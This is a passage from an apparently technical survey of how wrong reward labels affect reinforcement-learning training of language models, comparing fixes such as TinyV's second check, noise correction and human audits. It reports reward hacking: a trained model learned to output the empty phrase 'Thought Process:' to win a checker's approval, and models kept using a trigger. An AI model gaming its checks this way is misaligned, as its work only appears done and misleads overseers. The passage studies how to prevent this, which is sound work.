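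Answers that share more words with the reference are usually more likely to be correct, so the conditional advantage of word overlap should be positive. This suggests, though it is only a guess, that training on overlap labels would level off early more often than it would collapse. Training can also fail without a negative conditional advantage, as when search agents trained on F1 stopped answering.

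Wrong rejections should be less harmful when the model can avoid them by changing its style, for example by giving a name instead of a sentence. But when the reference itself is wrong, every correct answer to that question is rejected, however the model words it.

### TinyV

*TinyV* is the most detailed study of wrong rejections in training. Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. A rule-based checker with yes-or-no labels rejected about 226,000 correctly formatted answers. Two language models rechecked these and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

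The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The paper doesn't report how many answers the checker accepted. But four answers to each of 250,000 problems make a million, so if the checker accepted most of the others, it wrongly rejected roughly a tenth of the correct answers.

Differences in language were the most common cause of wrong rejections, for instance when the reference or the answer contained words as well as numbers. Differences in formatting and notation came next. During training, an average of about 20% of all answers were wrongly rejected. By the end, roughly half the training problems had had at least one correct answer rejected.

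To correct these errors, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognise correct answers that the checker had missed. It checks only rejected answers and can relabel them as good. Using it added 6% to the cost of training. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved after GRPO training with and without this second check.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, second check | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, second check |
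|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

Most of the improvement is on HardVerify-Math, which the researchers built from problems whose answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, the average gain is 0.2 points for the general model and 1.6 for the mathematics model. The AMC scores are consistent with a test of 83 problems, so the mathematics model's five-point gain there amounts to four more problems solved. The researchers also chose training problems on which the checker was known to make this mistake, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary set of training problems.

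### Comparing repairs

The repairs differ in cost and in the errors they address.

| Repair | Error it reduces | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More references | Rejected aliases and paraphrases | Writing them once | Never covers every wording |
| Second check on rejections | Wrong rejections of any kind | A small model running during training | Adds wrong acceptances |
| Noise-corrected rewards | Effects of random errors | A sample of correct labels | Cannot correct individual labels |
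| Training on one kind of label | Errors in the other kind | Discarded labels | Needs one kind to be reliable |
| Periodic human audits | Any, including new ones | Repeated human judgement | Finds errors without fixing them |

Adding references is the simplest repair for an overlap metric and requires no new program, but its effect on training seems modest. Chang and colleagues found that using five references instead of one did not clearly improve BLEU training. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers only slightly helped VeriFree, a method whose continuous reward is based on the probability the model gives to the reference answer. Correcting wrong references is more valuable, since the survey found no other remedy for them.

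Rechecking rejected answers helps most when the labels are strict. Exact match wrongly rejected 55% of InstructGPT's acceptable answers when the prompt included examples, and every answer it accepted counted as acceptable, so J was 0.45. If a second check accepted 90% of the wrongly rejected answers and 10% of the bad ones, J would rise to about 0.85. The same check would raise J only from 0.39 to 0.42 for the ROUGE-L labels on Llama's answers, because most of the errors in those labels are wrong acceptances, which are not rechecked.

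The trained model can learn to exploit the model that checks its answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a checking model that accepted empty reasoning phrases, after which 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". They also note that *TinyV* doesn't report how often its second check accepts wrong answers. A more accurate checker may not improve training much either. One that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

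Noise correction uses the known error rates to undo the shrinking of the signal:

corrected reward = (label − A) / J

With the error rates from the ROUGE-L example, the correction changes a good label to +1.23 and a bad one to −1.35, so the average is exactly 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for unacceptable ones. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. It still gives "Jane Eyre" the same reward as "Jane Austen" if both have good labels, so it can't repair a systematic error of that kind.

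*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects labels made by applying a cutoff to a reward model's scores, so it is relevant to other continuous scores too. It estimates one pair of error rates from a small set of answers with known labels. Gupta and Joshi report that this improved mathematics results by up to 6.7 points. A correction by Cai and colleagues needs only the rate of wrong rejections, which it estimates by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small checking model. It gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers, but it failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

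Trusting only one kind of label makes error rates unnecessary. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checks whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. For example, a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have faults. In the paper's data, 20% to 78% of accepted answers were wrong, depending on the task and the check.

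The method lowers the probability of rejected answers and never directly rewards accepted ones. For a rejected answer, the loss is

loss = (c / G) × (2 / β) × log(1 + (π / π₀)^β)

where *c* of the G answers in the group passed, π is the answer's current probability, π₀ is its probability under a reference model, and β controls how quickly the push fades as the answer becomes rarer. If no answer passed, the loss is zero, because the labels then give no hint of where the probability should go instead.

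On five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% with GRPO. With a single attempt, GRPO did better on two programming benchmarks (37.2% against 26.9%, and 29.4% against 25.3%), so it would be the better choice on those for a user who sees only one answer.

Strict exact match has the opposite bias. It is usually right when it accepts an answer but often wrong when it rejects one, so filtering is the natural one-sided method for it. ROUGE-L with a very low cutoff suits neither approach well. On Llama's answers, 81% of ROUGE-L's "bad" labels and 68% of its "good" labels were right.

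Human audits can catch errors that appear only as the model changes. The closest evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues, who replaced the faulty labels with correct ones at regular intervals. With correct labels every tenth step, learning that would have plateaued early was only delayed. Preventing a collapse took correct labels every second step, and even then the model in most cases kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning. At 256 answers per step, people would have had to judge 12,800 answers over 500 steps to correct every tenth step, and 64,000 to correct every second step.

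Audits that only measure the errors need far fewer judgements. Judging 200 answers every 100 steps would take 1,000 judgements over the same run. If half of each sample were unacceptable, the audit would estimate the rate of wrong acceptances to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to notice a large rise and stop. A check before training can also help. Zhang sampled 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and used them to predict fairly well which problems would later produce wrong acceptances (a rank correlation of 0.80). A developer could do the same with an overlap metric and correct the worst references before training starts.
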